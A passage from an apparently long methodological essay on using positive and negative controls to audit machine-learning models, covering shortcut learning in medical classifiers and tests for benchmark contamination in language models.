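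| Combined reader | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Perfect disease reader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Reversal detects the combined reader, which had a perfect AUC within each hospital and at Hospital C. Reversal would still miss the model that corrects for the brightness of Hospital B's scanner, because that model's scores are independent of the hospital given the diagnosis.

Planting a confounder doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The audit clearly identified three of the four, described the other only vaguely, and raised no false alarms. Counting the fifth correlation as a positive control would have made the audit appear to miss a shortcut that the classifiers had never learned.

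The control model guards against false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three types of explanation method on models with planted artefacts. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially for artefacts like a background blur. Methods that highlight important parts of the input also sometimes implicated artefacts that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, found that explanations do contain significant information about unknown planted signals. These findings can both be true if a statistical comparison picks up differences that a person looking at the explanations would miss.

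### EEG references and ECG devices

An EEG electrode measures voltage relative to a reference, such as the average of all the electrodes, one electrode at the top of the head, or the two ears linked together. Changing the reference changes the waveform but not the brain activity, so researchers can produce several versions of one recording that differ only in the reference. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) used such versions to test an audit of classifiers built on physiological foundation models, which produce embeddings of signals such as EEGs.

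For the planted case, the researchers trained ten small networks of their own. They then fitted exposed classifiers to data in which one reference accounted for 60% of the abnormal recordings but only about 7% of the normal ones. They fitted control classifiers to data in which the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis. The table shows the results for five of the networks and for two released foundation models, which I discuss below.

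| Network and confounder | Classifier | Aligned | Independent | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG networks, planted reference | Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 | 0.225 |
| | Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 | |
| ECGFounder, natural device | Exposed | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.023 |
| | Control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 | |
| CLEF-Small, natural device | Exposed | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.060 |
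| | Control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 | |

The other five EEG networks, which had a different training objective, had a gap of 0.197. In the aligned test, the exposed classifiers beat the controls by 0.06, so a developer who compared them on data like the training data would have wrongly picked an exposed one.

An exposed classifier gave one normal recording a 0.76 probability of being abnormal with the average reference, but 0.14 and 0.19 with the other two. Changing only the reference altered the exposed classifiers' decisions for 44.5% of recordings and the control classifiers' decisions for 13.8%. The changes in the controls' decisions did not favour either diagnosis, and their AUC stayed flat.

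The researchers then looked for the part of the embedding responsible. They averaged how the embeddings of the training recordings shifted between references, which gave two directions, and removed those directions without retraining the classifiers. The gap fell to within 0.003 of zero in every network. In one network, it fell from 0.228 to −0.002, whereas ten trials of removing two random directions left it between 0.221 and 0.231. These random removals are a negative control, and they rule out the possibility that removing just any two directions would have closed the gap.

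The natural confounder was the device that recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG). Among 8,888 ECGs from one site, 82% of those from one device were normal, compared with 29% from another. The gaps were much smaller than in the planted case and harder to interpret. The device was correlated with the recording year and the type of patient, and a classifier given only age, sex and year had a gap of 0.061. The control classifiers also did worse when the researchers reversed the association. The gap subtracts that loss, so it measures only the extra reliance that came from the association in training, which may be less than the total reliance.

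Targeted removal cut the gap by 91% for ECGFounder with little loss of diagnostic performance. For CLEF-Small, it also removed diagnostic information and lowered the AUC by 0.039, so the researchers rejected the remedy. The gap was 0.00007 for a pair of devices that had almost no association with diagnosis.

### A positive control with its own confounder

A positive control can fail because the control itself is faulty. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their audit uses an image generator with a separate setting for each of seven features on a dermatologists' checklist. The auditor changes one setting from 0 to 1, holds the other six fixed, and records how much the classifier's output changes.

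For positive controls, the researchers trained classifiers to separate the top quarter of images from the bottom quarter on a single feature. They decided in advance that the audit had to identify that feature as the strongest positive influence from at least three of four starting points (sets of values for the other features). It did so from all four in the control for pigmentation and from none in the control for blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over the lesion.

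Almost no images had a veil (only 41 of 33,126 had a veil score of at least 0.5), so the top and bottom quarters differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels and −1.12 in pigment network. The classifier had probably learned these other features, and in the audit, the vessel knob had a much larger effect than the veil knob.

The researchers built new controls by pairing images that had the same melanoma label and similar values for every checklist feature except one, which was high in one image and low in the other. That feature differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations, and no other differed by more than 0.16. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 new controls, which covered four features. With labels from a second model, it was right in 12 out of 12 controls for three of the features, but there were too few pairs to test the fourth.

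This repaired the test for those four features but not for veil. The veil knob did not reliably change veil more than the other knobs did, so the researchers built no matched control for it. The original failure may therefore have come partly from the generator. The researchers chose the new design after seeing the first one fail, although they set the rule for passing before each new run.

A rival method, TCAV, had passed the faulty veil control. TCAV measures how sensitive a classifier is to a direction in its internal activity that separates images with a feature from other images. The researchers chose those images using the same veil scores that had defined the control, so TCAV and the control shared an error. TCAV passed only 11 of the 16 matched controls.

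Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. Under the rule for positive controls, four would have counted as pigmentation detectors. Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18, though the effect was usually weak. A better criterion was how far the largest effect stood out relative to the spread of the classifier's outputs. For pigment network and blood vessels, it separated the matched controls from all 18 shuffled-label classifiers. It also separated seven of the eight pigmentation controls from them, but it did not work for the fourth feature.

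### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

An auditor can also vary the model instead of the test data. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age, which is a real risk factor for many diseases. They gave a chest X-ray network a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features used for the diagnosis. They could make those features encode age more or less strongly by changing the size and sign of the training signal from this output.

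They trained five networks with each of 25 settings, 125 in all. For each network, they measured how accurately a new linear model could read age from the features and how much the diagnostic error rates varied with age. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding of age, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

The method was checked on networks trained with images selected to strengthen or remove the association between age and effusion. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with larger errors in predicting age were fairer.

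| Training data | Difference in mean age, with and without effusion | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.1 years | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Measuring only how well a network encodes age would not have shown whether it relied on age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of age with balanced training data and by 47% with biased data.

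Brown and colleagues kept the data and the architecture the same, so a systematic difference between settings must come from the change in training. If an auditor instead compared networks from different hospitals and found that those encoding age more strongly were less fair, the cause might be the hospitals' data. But removing age information from the features may also remove signs of disease that resemble ageing, and the networks with the least age information were less accurate at diagnosis. The researchers excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8, but smaller losses in accuracy could still affect error rates differently at different ages.

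The balanced data provide a partial control, because the same pressure to remove age information did not systematically change fairness there. However, those networks were already nearly fair, so they had little room to improve. A stronger check would remove information about an unrelated attribute to the same degree, similar to removing random directions from the EEG embeddings.

The researchers also applied the test to a skin model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and they concluded that the unfairness did not seem to come from a shortcut. This null result is weak because, with about 100 networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.36 to 0.02, which includes the −0.22 they had taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

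One simulation used images of handwritten digits with coloured squares planted in them. The test flagged all 50 cases in which colour and label were strongly associated, and 3 of the 50 in which they were almost unrelated, close to the expected 5%. These results show how the test behaves at the two extremes, but the acne result probably lies somewhere in between.

### Comparing three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares three models. The first is the model under audit, the second was trained for the same task on balanced data, and the third predicts the suspected confounder, such as sex. For each model, OSCAR ranks the regions of the image by their influence on the output. It then checks whether the rankings for the audited model and the confounder predictor are similar beyond what the balanced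 model's ranking would explain.

In one test, the audited models learned to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. It fell as they added more of the rare combinations, and eventually became negative. The person's sex remained almost equally easy to predict from the models' features, with an AUC of 0.98 for the most biased version of one network and 0.97 for the balanced one.

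The p-values are less convincing because the researchers obtained them by shuffling the regions. Neighbouring regions have similar influence, so the regions are not exchangeable and the p-values are probably too small. The same region can also influence two models for different reasons. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a summary over a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that occur only in some images or in different places from image to image.

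Achara and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by reducing the weight of the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and increasing the weight of those it linked to hair. In one network, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of sex and hair colour from 21% to 75%. When they moved the weights to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21%. The same change made little difference on chest X-rays, where the cues for sex may be spread across the image.

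### The smallest reliance an audit would find

A report of a null result should state the smallest reliance that the audit would probably have detected. For an estimate with a roughly normal distribution, this is about 2.8 standard errors, with a cut-off of 0.05 and 80% power. The confidence interval for ECGFounder's gap implies a standard error of about 0.0013, so that audit could probably have detected a gap of 0.004. Mussabayeva and colleagues had said beforehand that gaps below 0.01 were too small to matter, so the audit was precise enough.

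Their written rule is riskier because it returns "no reliance" if the gap is below 0.01 or if its confidence interval includes zero. A small, noisy study could therefore give that result for almost any model. A safer rule would require the whole interval to lie below 0.01. The pair of devices with almost no association easily meets this standard, with an upper limit of 0.00016.

When no formula is available, auditors can plant the confounder at several strengths, repeat the audit many times at each, and report the weakest reliance that the audit usually catches. Spisak did this in simulations for the partial confounder test. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, planted differences between groups in artificial embeddings and ran 12 detectors on them. Five detectors flagged a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and seven or eight flagged 0.5. If an auditor requires seven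 to agree, the detection threshold is between those sizes. Three detectors also flagged every dataset with no difference, so they would have looked excellent on positive controls alone. But these detectors measure availability. To test for reliance, the auditor has to vary how much a model uses the confounder, as *Hide and Seek* (2026) does by injecting a shortcut at rates from 0% to 100%.

An audit can also catch every one of a few positive controls and still have a high miss rate. If it catches 16 out of 16 independent cases, it could still miss up to 17% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their 16 controls were not independent, because each group of four shared the same training pairs. If the sample is counted as four features instead of 16 controls, the audit could miss about half of the features like them.

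### Why a planted confounder may be easier to find

These calculations apply to natural confounders only if the planted ones are similar, and they often aren't. The planted EEG reference produced a gap four to ten times as large as the natural ECG devices did. Part of the difference may come from the data and the networks, but the planted association was also stronger, with an odds ratio of 21 compared with about 11. The reference was easy to isolate, whereas the ECG device was associated with the patients' age and the year.

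*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found a similar contrast in an audit of criteria for predicting preferences. Its statistical tests flagged both versions of a planted token, whose AUC fell from about 0.70 to 0.50 within groups matched on the suspect feature. The tests flagged none of 112 genuine quality criteria, but they flagged only 6 of 68 naturally occurring nuisance criteria. To catch the rest, the audit relied on a separate judgement of what each criterion meant.

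The training used to plant a confounder can also make it artificially easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models that researchers had given an unusual property, such as a false belief, by further training on a narrow set of texts. Comparing the models' internal activity before and after this training revealed what the training was about, even when the models were reading unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the differences, but sometimes made the models learn the intended property less well.

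A more realistic positive control keeps the confounder as it naturally appears in the data and changes only how often it occurs with the label. The biased effusion data were built this way, since every X-ray was real and only the selection was artificial. Auditors can then weaken the association until it matches the one in the data they want to audit. They should also use the same kind of model as the one they want to audit, because an audit that works on a small EEG network may not work on a large foundation model.

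## Detecting prior exposure to benchmark questions in language models

Auditors seldom know what data developers used to train a large language model. This is a particular problem for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. For example, anyone can download the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so the training data may include the questions later used to test the model. Researchers call this contamination.

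Prior exposure to benchmark questions is a confounder of measured ability, because a model can give the right answer from memory. Suppose a model can work out 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. An auditor who knew which questions the model had memorised could score it on the rest. Usually nobody outside the company that trained the model knows which ones these are, so exposure is an unmeasured confounder, like smoking in the coffee study. The auditor therefore needs a comparison that should show no difference if the model never saw the questions.

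### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a language model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to them in other orders. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it is trained on. The published order is usually arbitrary, but a model trained on the file may still assign it a higher probability than other orders. There is no reason to expect this from a model that never saw the file.

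Like Fisher's permutation test, the test assumes exchangeability, but of questions instead of patients. If every order of the questions was equally likely when the benchmark was made, and the model is independent of the benchmark file, then the log-probability of the published order has the same distribution as that of a random shuffle. Its rank among m shuffles is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 positions, so the usual p-value applies, (b + 1) / (m + 1), where b is the number of shuffles with a higher log-probability.

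With m shuffles, this p-value cannot be below 1 / (m + 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 shuffles. Reaching 10⁻¹¹ would take about 100 billion shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole benchmark for each one. For a small p-value, the published order must also score higher than nearly all the shuffles, but a model may give some orders high scores for reasons unrelated to prior exposure, such as duplicate questions appearing side by side.

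Oren and colleagues therefore developed a version that splits the benchmark into pieces, or shards:

1. Divide the file into r shards of neighbouring questions.
2. For each shard, compute the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability over several shuffles of that shard.
3. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average of these r differences is above zero.

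If the differences in 50 shards average 2, with a standard deviation of 5, then t = 2 / (5/√50) ≈ 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003. The test can detect exposure even when the published order is only somewhat more probable than average in most shards, and the p-value can be arbitrarily small. However, the test is only approximately valid, and the proof assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution.

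As a positive control, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. They shuffled each test set first, which guaranteed exchangeability. The sharded test detected all seven test sets that appeared at least 10 times in the training data, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, with one to seven copies, it began to detect some test sets at two copies, and the detection threshold was around four.

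They then tested four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of science questions (p = 0.001), a result they considered borderline because they had run so many tests. As a negative control, they also tested BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. A low p-value for BioMedLM would have suggested that a benchmark's order was not arbitrary.

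That problem did arise with MMLU, a collection of 57 tests. On 14 of them, the exposure check flagged either BioMedLM or GPT-2, and GPT-2 is older than MMLU, so it cannot have trained on it. The researchers excluded these 14 and found combined p-values on the other 43 of 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They treated these results as suggestive because they had filtered the tests informally.

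A small p-value on an exchangeable benchmark is strong evidence that the training data contained the file, but it does not measure how much this raised the model's score. A large p-value is only weak evidence that the model never saw the questions, because the test depends on the model having learned them in sequence. It would miss questions that entered the training data one at a time, in a different order, or reworded. The test also requires log-probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

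### Text that gives away its age

Other methods test for exposure one text at a time. A membership inference attack uses a model's response to a text, such as the probability it assigns to the words, to guess whether the text was in the training data. To evaluate an attack, researchers need texts that the model trained on (members) and texts that it did not (non-members). When the training data are secret, they often choose members from before the model's cut-off date and non-members from after it, which confounds membership with date.

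Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured the effect with classifiers that never query the model. They tried to separate members from non-members in eight published evaluation datasets using only the text, mostly by looking for words that distinguish the two groups. The classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets. The table shows six of them.

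| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found, at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Members found, at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI | Members found, at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members found, at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

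In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 or later was enough to beat the best attack. For the arXiv papers, the classifier labelled a paper a member if all its citations were from before 2022.

In the Project Gutenberg dataset, restricting members and non-members to books published between 1850 and 1910 matched them on the obvious confounder, publication date, but left other differences. The members were added to the online library earlier, and the library had since changed details of the preface it adds to each book, such as a link ending that went from ".htm" to ".html". Even with the preface removed, the blind classifier identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

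A blind classifier plays the same role here as sorting pneumonia patients by hospital alone. It shows how much an attack could achieve without detecting any memory of the text. Das and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from the existing evaluations whether the attacks work. The attacks may still work, but slightly outperforming the blind classifier would not be enough to show that one does, since it might be using a better clue to the date.

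One way to test membership inference attacks without this kind of confounder is to use models whose developers split the data at random before training, so that training and held-out texts are exchangeable. The Pile, a large public collection of text with an official test set, was split this way. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work by Duan and colleagues that tested the attacks on models trained on the Pile and found them barely better than chance.

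### A blind model for tables

When no random split exists, an auditor can run the whole audit on a second model that was never trained on the suspect data. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) did this to find out whether a particular table had been in the original training data of a model that makes predictions from tables. Such a model receives a table with known answers, such as which customers repaid a loan, and predicts the answers for new rows without further training.

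One study changed each table in many ways and recorded how the model's predictions responded. In one test, it took the rows to be predicted, attached wrong answers, and copied them into the table of examples. A model that remembered the original table might still give the right answers. The study combined hundreds of these measurements into a fingerprint of each table. An internal auditor, who knows some of the training tables, can train a classifier on the fingerprints. An external auditor, who knows only tables that were not used in training, looks for fingerprints that differ from those of the unused tables.

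The blind model was TabPFN-2.5, trained on freshly generated artificial tables. The table below gives AUCs for telling training tables from others.

| Model under audit | Internal audit | Same audit, blind model | External audit | Same audit, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| TabDPT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
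| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Most of the distance between TabDPT's 0.70 and 0.50 also appears with a model that never had the tables, so the 0.70 alone is not clear evidence of a leak. With a simpler classifier, the model without the tables did slightly better. The internal result for SAP-RPT-1-OSS is much harder to explain without memory of the tables.

The gap between the two models is only a rough measure of that memory, because the blind model has a different design and training history and may respond differently to ordinary variation between tables. In the external audit of SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the gap of 0.21 is partly due to the blind model scoring below chance. A closer control would be a second copy of the audited model, trained on a random half of the same tables.

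### Original and rewritten questions

None of these methods estimates how much exposure raised a benchmark score. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) try to estimate this by comparing each published question with two new versions of it. For GSM8K, the new versions have different names and sentence structure but the same numbers, logic and answer. A model that can solve the problem should do about equally well on all three versions, whereas one that remembers the published wording may do better on the original.

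For each question, the audit takes the score on the original (1 if correct, 0 if not) and subtracts the average score on the two rewrites. A model that gets the original and one rewrite right has a difference of 0.5 on that question. The public-form advantage, Δ_B, is the average difference over all questions in benchmark B.

Rewriting can also make a question harder or easier by accident. Opoku and Banahene therefore split the advantage into two parts, Δ_B = τ_B + b_B, where τ_B comes from exposure and b_B is the gap the same model would have shown without exposure. Because b_B cannot be observed directly, they estimated it using a control bank of new questions, which they wrote, kept private, and rewrote in the same way. No model can have trained on these questions, so any average gap between originals and rewrites, b_C, comes from the rewriting.

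The control bank is a negative control, and it clearly meets the first condition, because exposure cannot affect it. The second condition, a shared bias structure, becomes the assumption

|b_B − b_C| ≤ ρ.

The condition is that rewriting changes difficulty by the same amount in the benchmark and the control bank, to within a margin ρ. Stating the margin as a number lets readers dispute it, which is an improvement on the usual practice in epidemiology.

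Let [L_Δ, U_Δ] be a confidence interval for Δ_B and [L_C, U_C] one for b_C. The assumption puts b_B between L_C − ρ and U_C + ρ. Since τ_B = Δ_B − b_B, it must lie in

[L_Δ − U_C − ρ, U_Δ − L_C + ρ].

If each of the two intervals has 97.5% coverage, this one has at least 95%.

The interval for τ_B can be wide, as it is for Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on GSM8K. The model answered 82.0% of the originals and 80.3% of the rewrites correctly, an advantage of 0.018 after rounding, with a 97.5% interval of about −0.022 to 0.058. In the control bank, the gap was 0.008, with an interval of −0.048 to 0.064. With ρ = 0.02, the lower end for τ_B is −0.022 − 0.064 − 0.02 ≈ −0.11, and the upper end is 0.058 + 0.048 + 0.02 ≈ 0.13. Familiarity with the wording could therefore have raised the score by up to 13 points, or not at all.

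The control bank contributes more to this width than the benchmark because it had only 60 questions, compared with 200 from GSM8K. A smaller ρ would narrow the interval but could make it miss the true value. In simulations with 800 questions in each set and a true mismatch of 0.05, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 99.97% of the time with ρ = 0.05, but only 44.5% with ρ = 0.

b_B and b_C may well differ. A language model drafted both the rewrites and the control bank, so the control gap compares one machine-written text with another, whereas people wrote the GSM8K originals. This would cause a mismatch if machine-written text is slightly easier or harder for models to process.

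### Five models without a visible advantage

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. They had decided in advance to report an advantage only if the intervals for Δ_B and τ_B both excluded zero. None of the ten model-benchmark pairs met this rule. The estimates of Δ_B ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points. The upper ends of their intervals were about five points or less in four pairs and at most 21 points in the other six.

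In the first GSM8K results, a limit on answer length had cut off as many as 40.7% of one model's answers. With a longer limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 71% to 93%, but its advantage on the original wording stayed close to zero, and the conclusions about the other models did not change.

The audit's full rule had little power. In simulations with a planted advantage of ten points, the interval for Δ_B excluded zero in 96% of GSM8K audits, but the full rule reported an advantage in only 5%. For ARC, the figures were 100% and 11%. With 800 GSM8K questions and 200 questions in the control bank, the full rule would report an advantage in 58% of GSM8K audits. The results therefore bound the visible advantage fairly well but provide little evidence about how much of it could come from exposure.

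A restricted permutation test can detect smaller advantages. Under the null hypothesis, the three versions of a question are exchangeable, so the auditor can choose at random which version counts as the original, separately for each question. With 100 GSM8K questions, this test detected a ten-point advantage in 77% of simulations, while the distribution-free interval that the researchers use for such small samples detected it in none.

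But exchangeability is much less plausible here than in the test of question order. If rewriting alone lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, the largest gap in any of the control banks, the permutation test would reject the null hypothesis 69% of the time even without contamination. Opoku and Banahene recommend the test of question order for positive evidence of contamination.

### Leaks that survive rewriting

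They also planted leaks to check what the audit could detect. They further trained each of four models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on a mixture that included the published wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions. The other 100 served as controls, because further training can change a model's general ability. In one run, accuracy on the control questions fell by nine points. The effect of a leak is the change on the leaked questions minus the change on the control questions. The table shows this effect in percentage points, averaged over four training runs per model.

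| Model | Leaked wording | Rewrites never used in training | Difference visible to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, a leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on rewrites the model had never seen. The audit measures the difference between the two, so it could detect only six of the 25 points. It missed about 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the model gained more on the rewrites than on the originals, as StableLM did.

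These models had learned something about the problems or their answers that did not depend on the exact wording. In CleanScore, τ_B therefore measures only the part of the exposure effect tied to the wording. If 76% of the total gain were invisible elsewhere too, a visible advantage of five points would correspond to a total gain of about 21 points. At the upper end of the interval, the visible advantage would set no upper limit on the total gain.

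The exact share may not apply to other models, because the leaks were deliberate and concentrated and the models were small. In one run, OLMo-2-1B also lost 34 points on its untouched questions, so its apparent gain came largely from forgetting the leaked questions less than the others. But the general finding is well supported, since the effect on unseen rewrites was positive in all 16 runs.

On ARC, the audit missed a leak because its rewrites changed the question but kept the four answer options word for word. The researchers trained StableLM on 100 questions, each followed by the text of its correct option. Relative to untouched questions, accuracy rose by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites, so the originals' measured advantage over the rewrites was −2 points. When the researchers also reworded the options, a gain of about 20 points remained. The same training without any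 leaked questions produced differences of at most two points.

An earlier attempt to plant this leak failed. The training text ended with the letter of the correct option, but the scoring method compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. The model learned to favour whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The training loss dropped normally, and the researchers discovered the problem only because they had set in advance a minimum gain for the leak to count as planted.

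### How much exposure an audit can detect

The power of an audit depends on how many questions the model was exposed to and how differently it responds to them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a limit that applies to any test. Suppose a fraction α of the questions was in the training data, and an auditor measures the model's response to m questions. Unexposed questions produce responses with distribution P₀, and exposed ones with distribution P₁. Let r be the probability of a response under P₁ divided by its probability under P₀. The separability s is defined by

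s² = the average of (r − 1)² over unexposed questions.

It is zero if exposure leaves no trace in the responses. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, s = 1 corresponds to a shift of about 0.83 standard deviations. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the power of any test is at most

0.05 + ½ √[(1 + α²s²)^m − 1].

If 1% of the questions were exposed and s = 1, no test on 200 questions could have more than 12% power. Using all 1,319 GSM8K questions would raise the limit only to 24%. The limit depends on the product α × s × √m, so if the exposed fraction is halved, the auditor needs four times as many questions to keep the same limit.

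A practical test usually averages some score, such as the probability the model assigns to each question. Let e be the difference in average score between exposed and unexposed questions, divided by the standard deviation among unexposed ones. For 80% power, the auditor needs about

m = (2.486 / (α × e))²

questions. If 10% were exposed and e = 0.5, this gives about 2,470, nearly twice as many as GSM8K has.

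The formula often underestimates the audit size needed when it gives a small number. Shihab and colleagues tried it on nine sets of texts for which they knew what the model had trained on. Audits of the recommended size had between 1% and 74% power, instead of 80%. Simulating the actual test on known exposed and unexposed texts worked better. It gave 79% to 92% power in eight cases and correctly produced no recommended size in the ninth.

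They also require four checks before anyone interprets an audit:

- A classifier that reads only the text must be unable to tell the exposed pool from the unexposed one.
- Scores on unexposed questions must have the same distribution in exposed and unexposed models.
- The distributions for exposed and unexposed questions must not change with the fraction exposed.
- Near-duplicates and repeated answers to one question must count as a single observation.

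The first check is again the blind baseline. In an initial experiment, the pools came from different collections of text, and a blind classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.95. When the researchers made the pools by splitting one collection at random, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54.

The effect of exposure on a model's scores also depends on the form of the exposure. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model further on questions from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, and compared it with a copy trained for just as long without them. Exact copies of the questions shifted the model's scores by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70, and copies with shuffled word order by 0.44. Training on the answers alone appeared to shift the scores by 0.19, but the model trained without the answers showed the same shift. The number of training examples differed between forms, so the ranking is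 only approximate. Calibrating an audit on exact copies would therefore overstate its power to detect other kinds of leak.

To estimate e, the auditor needs questions known to be in the model's training data and similar questions known not to be in it. Outsiders rarely have either for a closed model, so they cannot calculate the power of their audit.

### Looking for familiarity inside the model

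An auditor with access to a model's internal activations can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions. A probe, however, will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun's protocol therefore begins with the requirement that someone who reads only the text should be unable to tell the sets apart. It describes three ways to meet this requirement:

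- Put a random half of the questions into the training data and withhold the rest, which makes the halves exchangeable by construction.
- Write a new set to match the old one. GSM1k, for example, contains 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K.
- Use the training and held-out parts of one collection, such as the Pile.

In Braun's tests, blind classifiers had an accuracy of 0.86 on WikiMIA and between 0.49 and 0.52 on two parts of the Pile. The protocol does not allow a verdict on WikiMIA, regardless of the probe's result.

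Even small differences in wording can distort a probe's results, so the protocol also measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Differences in wording are already present in the first layer, while signs of memory should appear in later ones. But differences in wording can also become easier or harder for the probe to detect in later layers. Braun therefore splits the reference questions into two groups whose wording differs about as much as that of the suspect and reference sets. The model was exposed to neither group, so the probe's accuracy in telling them apart provides a baseline to subtract. A permutation test then retrains the probe on shuffled labels.

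None of the four comparisons on the Pile was significant. A stronger test used the models that Oren and colleagues had contaminated with PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. One of four comparisons was significant (p = 0.0075), but it came from a model trained on 7 copies of the questions, not the one trained on 50. The baseline was an estimate, and it varied more between random splits than the permutation test allowed for. Including that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

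The test of question order had detected the 50 copies of PIQA with a p-value too small for the software to represent. The probe plausibly missed them because it examines each question separately, while the order test combines evidence from whole sequences of questions. The probe's null result therefore reflects its limited sensitivity more than a lack of exposure in the model.

### Reserving questions in advance

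The creators of a benchmark could make prior exposure easier to detect. Oren and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions before release and saying so. Shuffling guarantees that the questions are exchangeable, as the test of question order assumes. Braun recommends withholding a random part of the benchmark. An auditor could then compare a model's accuracy on the public and private questions. This comparison would include gains from exposure that persist when the public questions are reworded, because nobody has published the private questions in any wording.

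Some families of models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others showed almost no gap. GSM1k's problems were written later, so they may be slightly harder, which could explain part of a gap. Randomly splitting one set of problems into public and withheld parts would remove that explanation.

For a model with about 80% accuracy, the comparison would still need roughly 1,000 questions in each half to detect a five-point difference with 80% power. It would also miss any general skill the model gained from practising on the public half, since that skill would raise its scores on both halves. An auditor who sends the private questions to a closed model also reveals them to its developer, so they may not stay private for the next audit.

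## Controls on the training, behaviour and internals of language models

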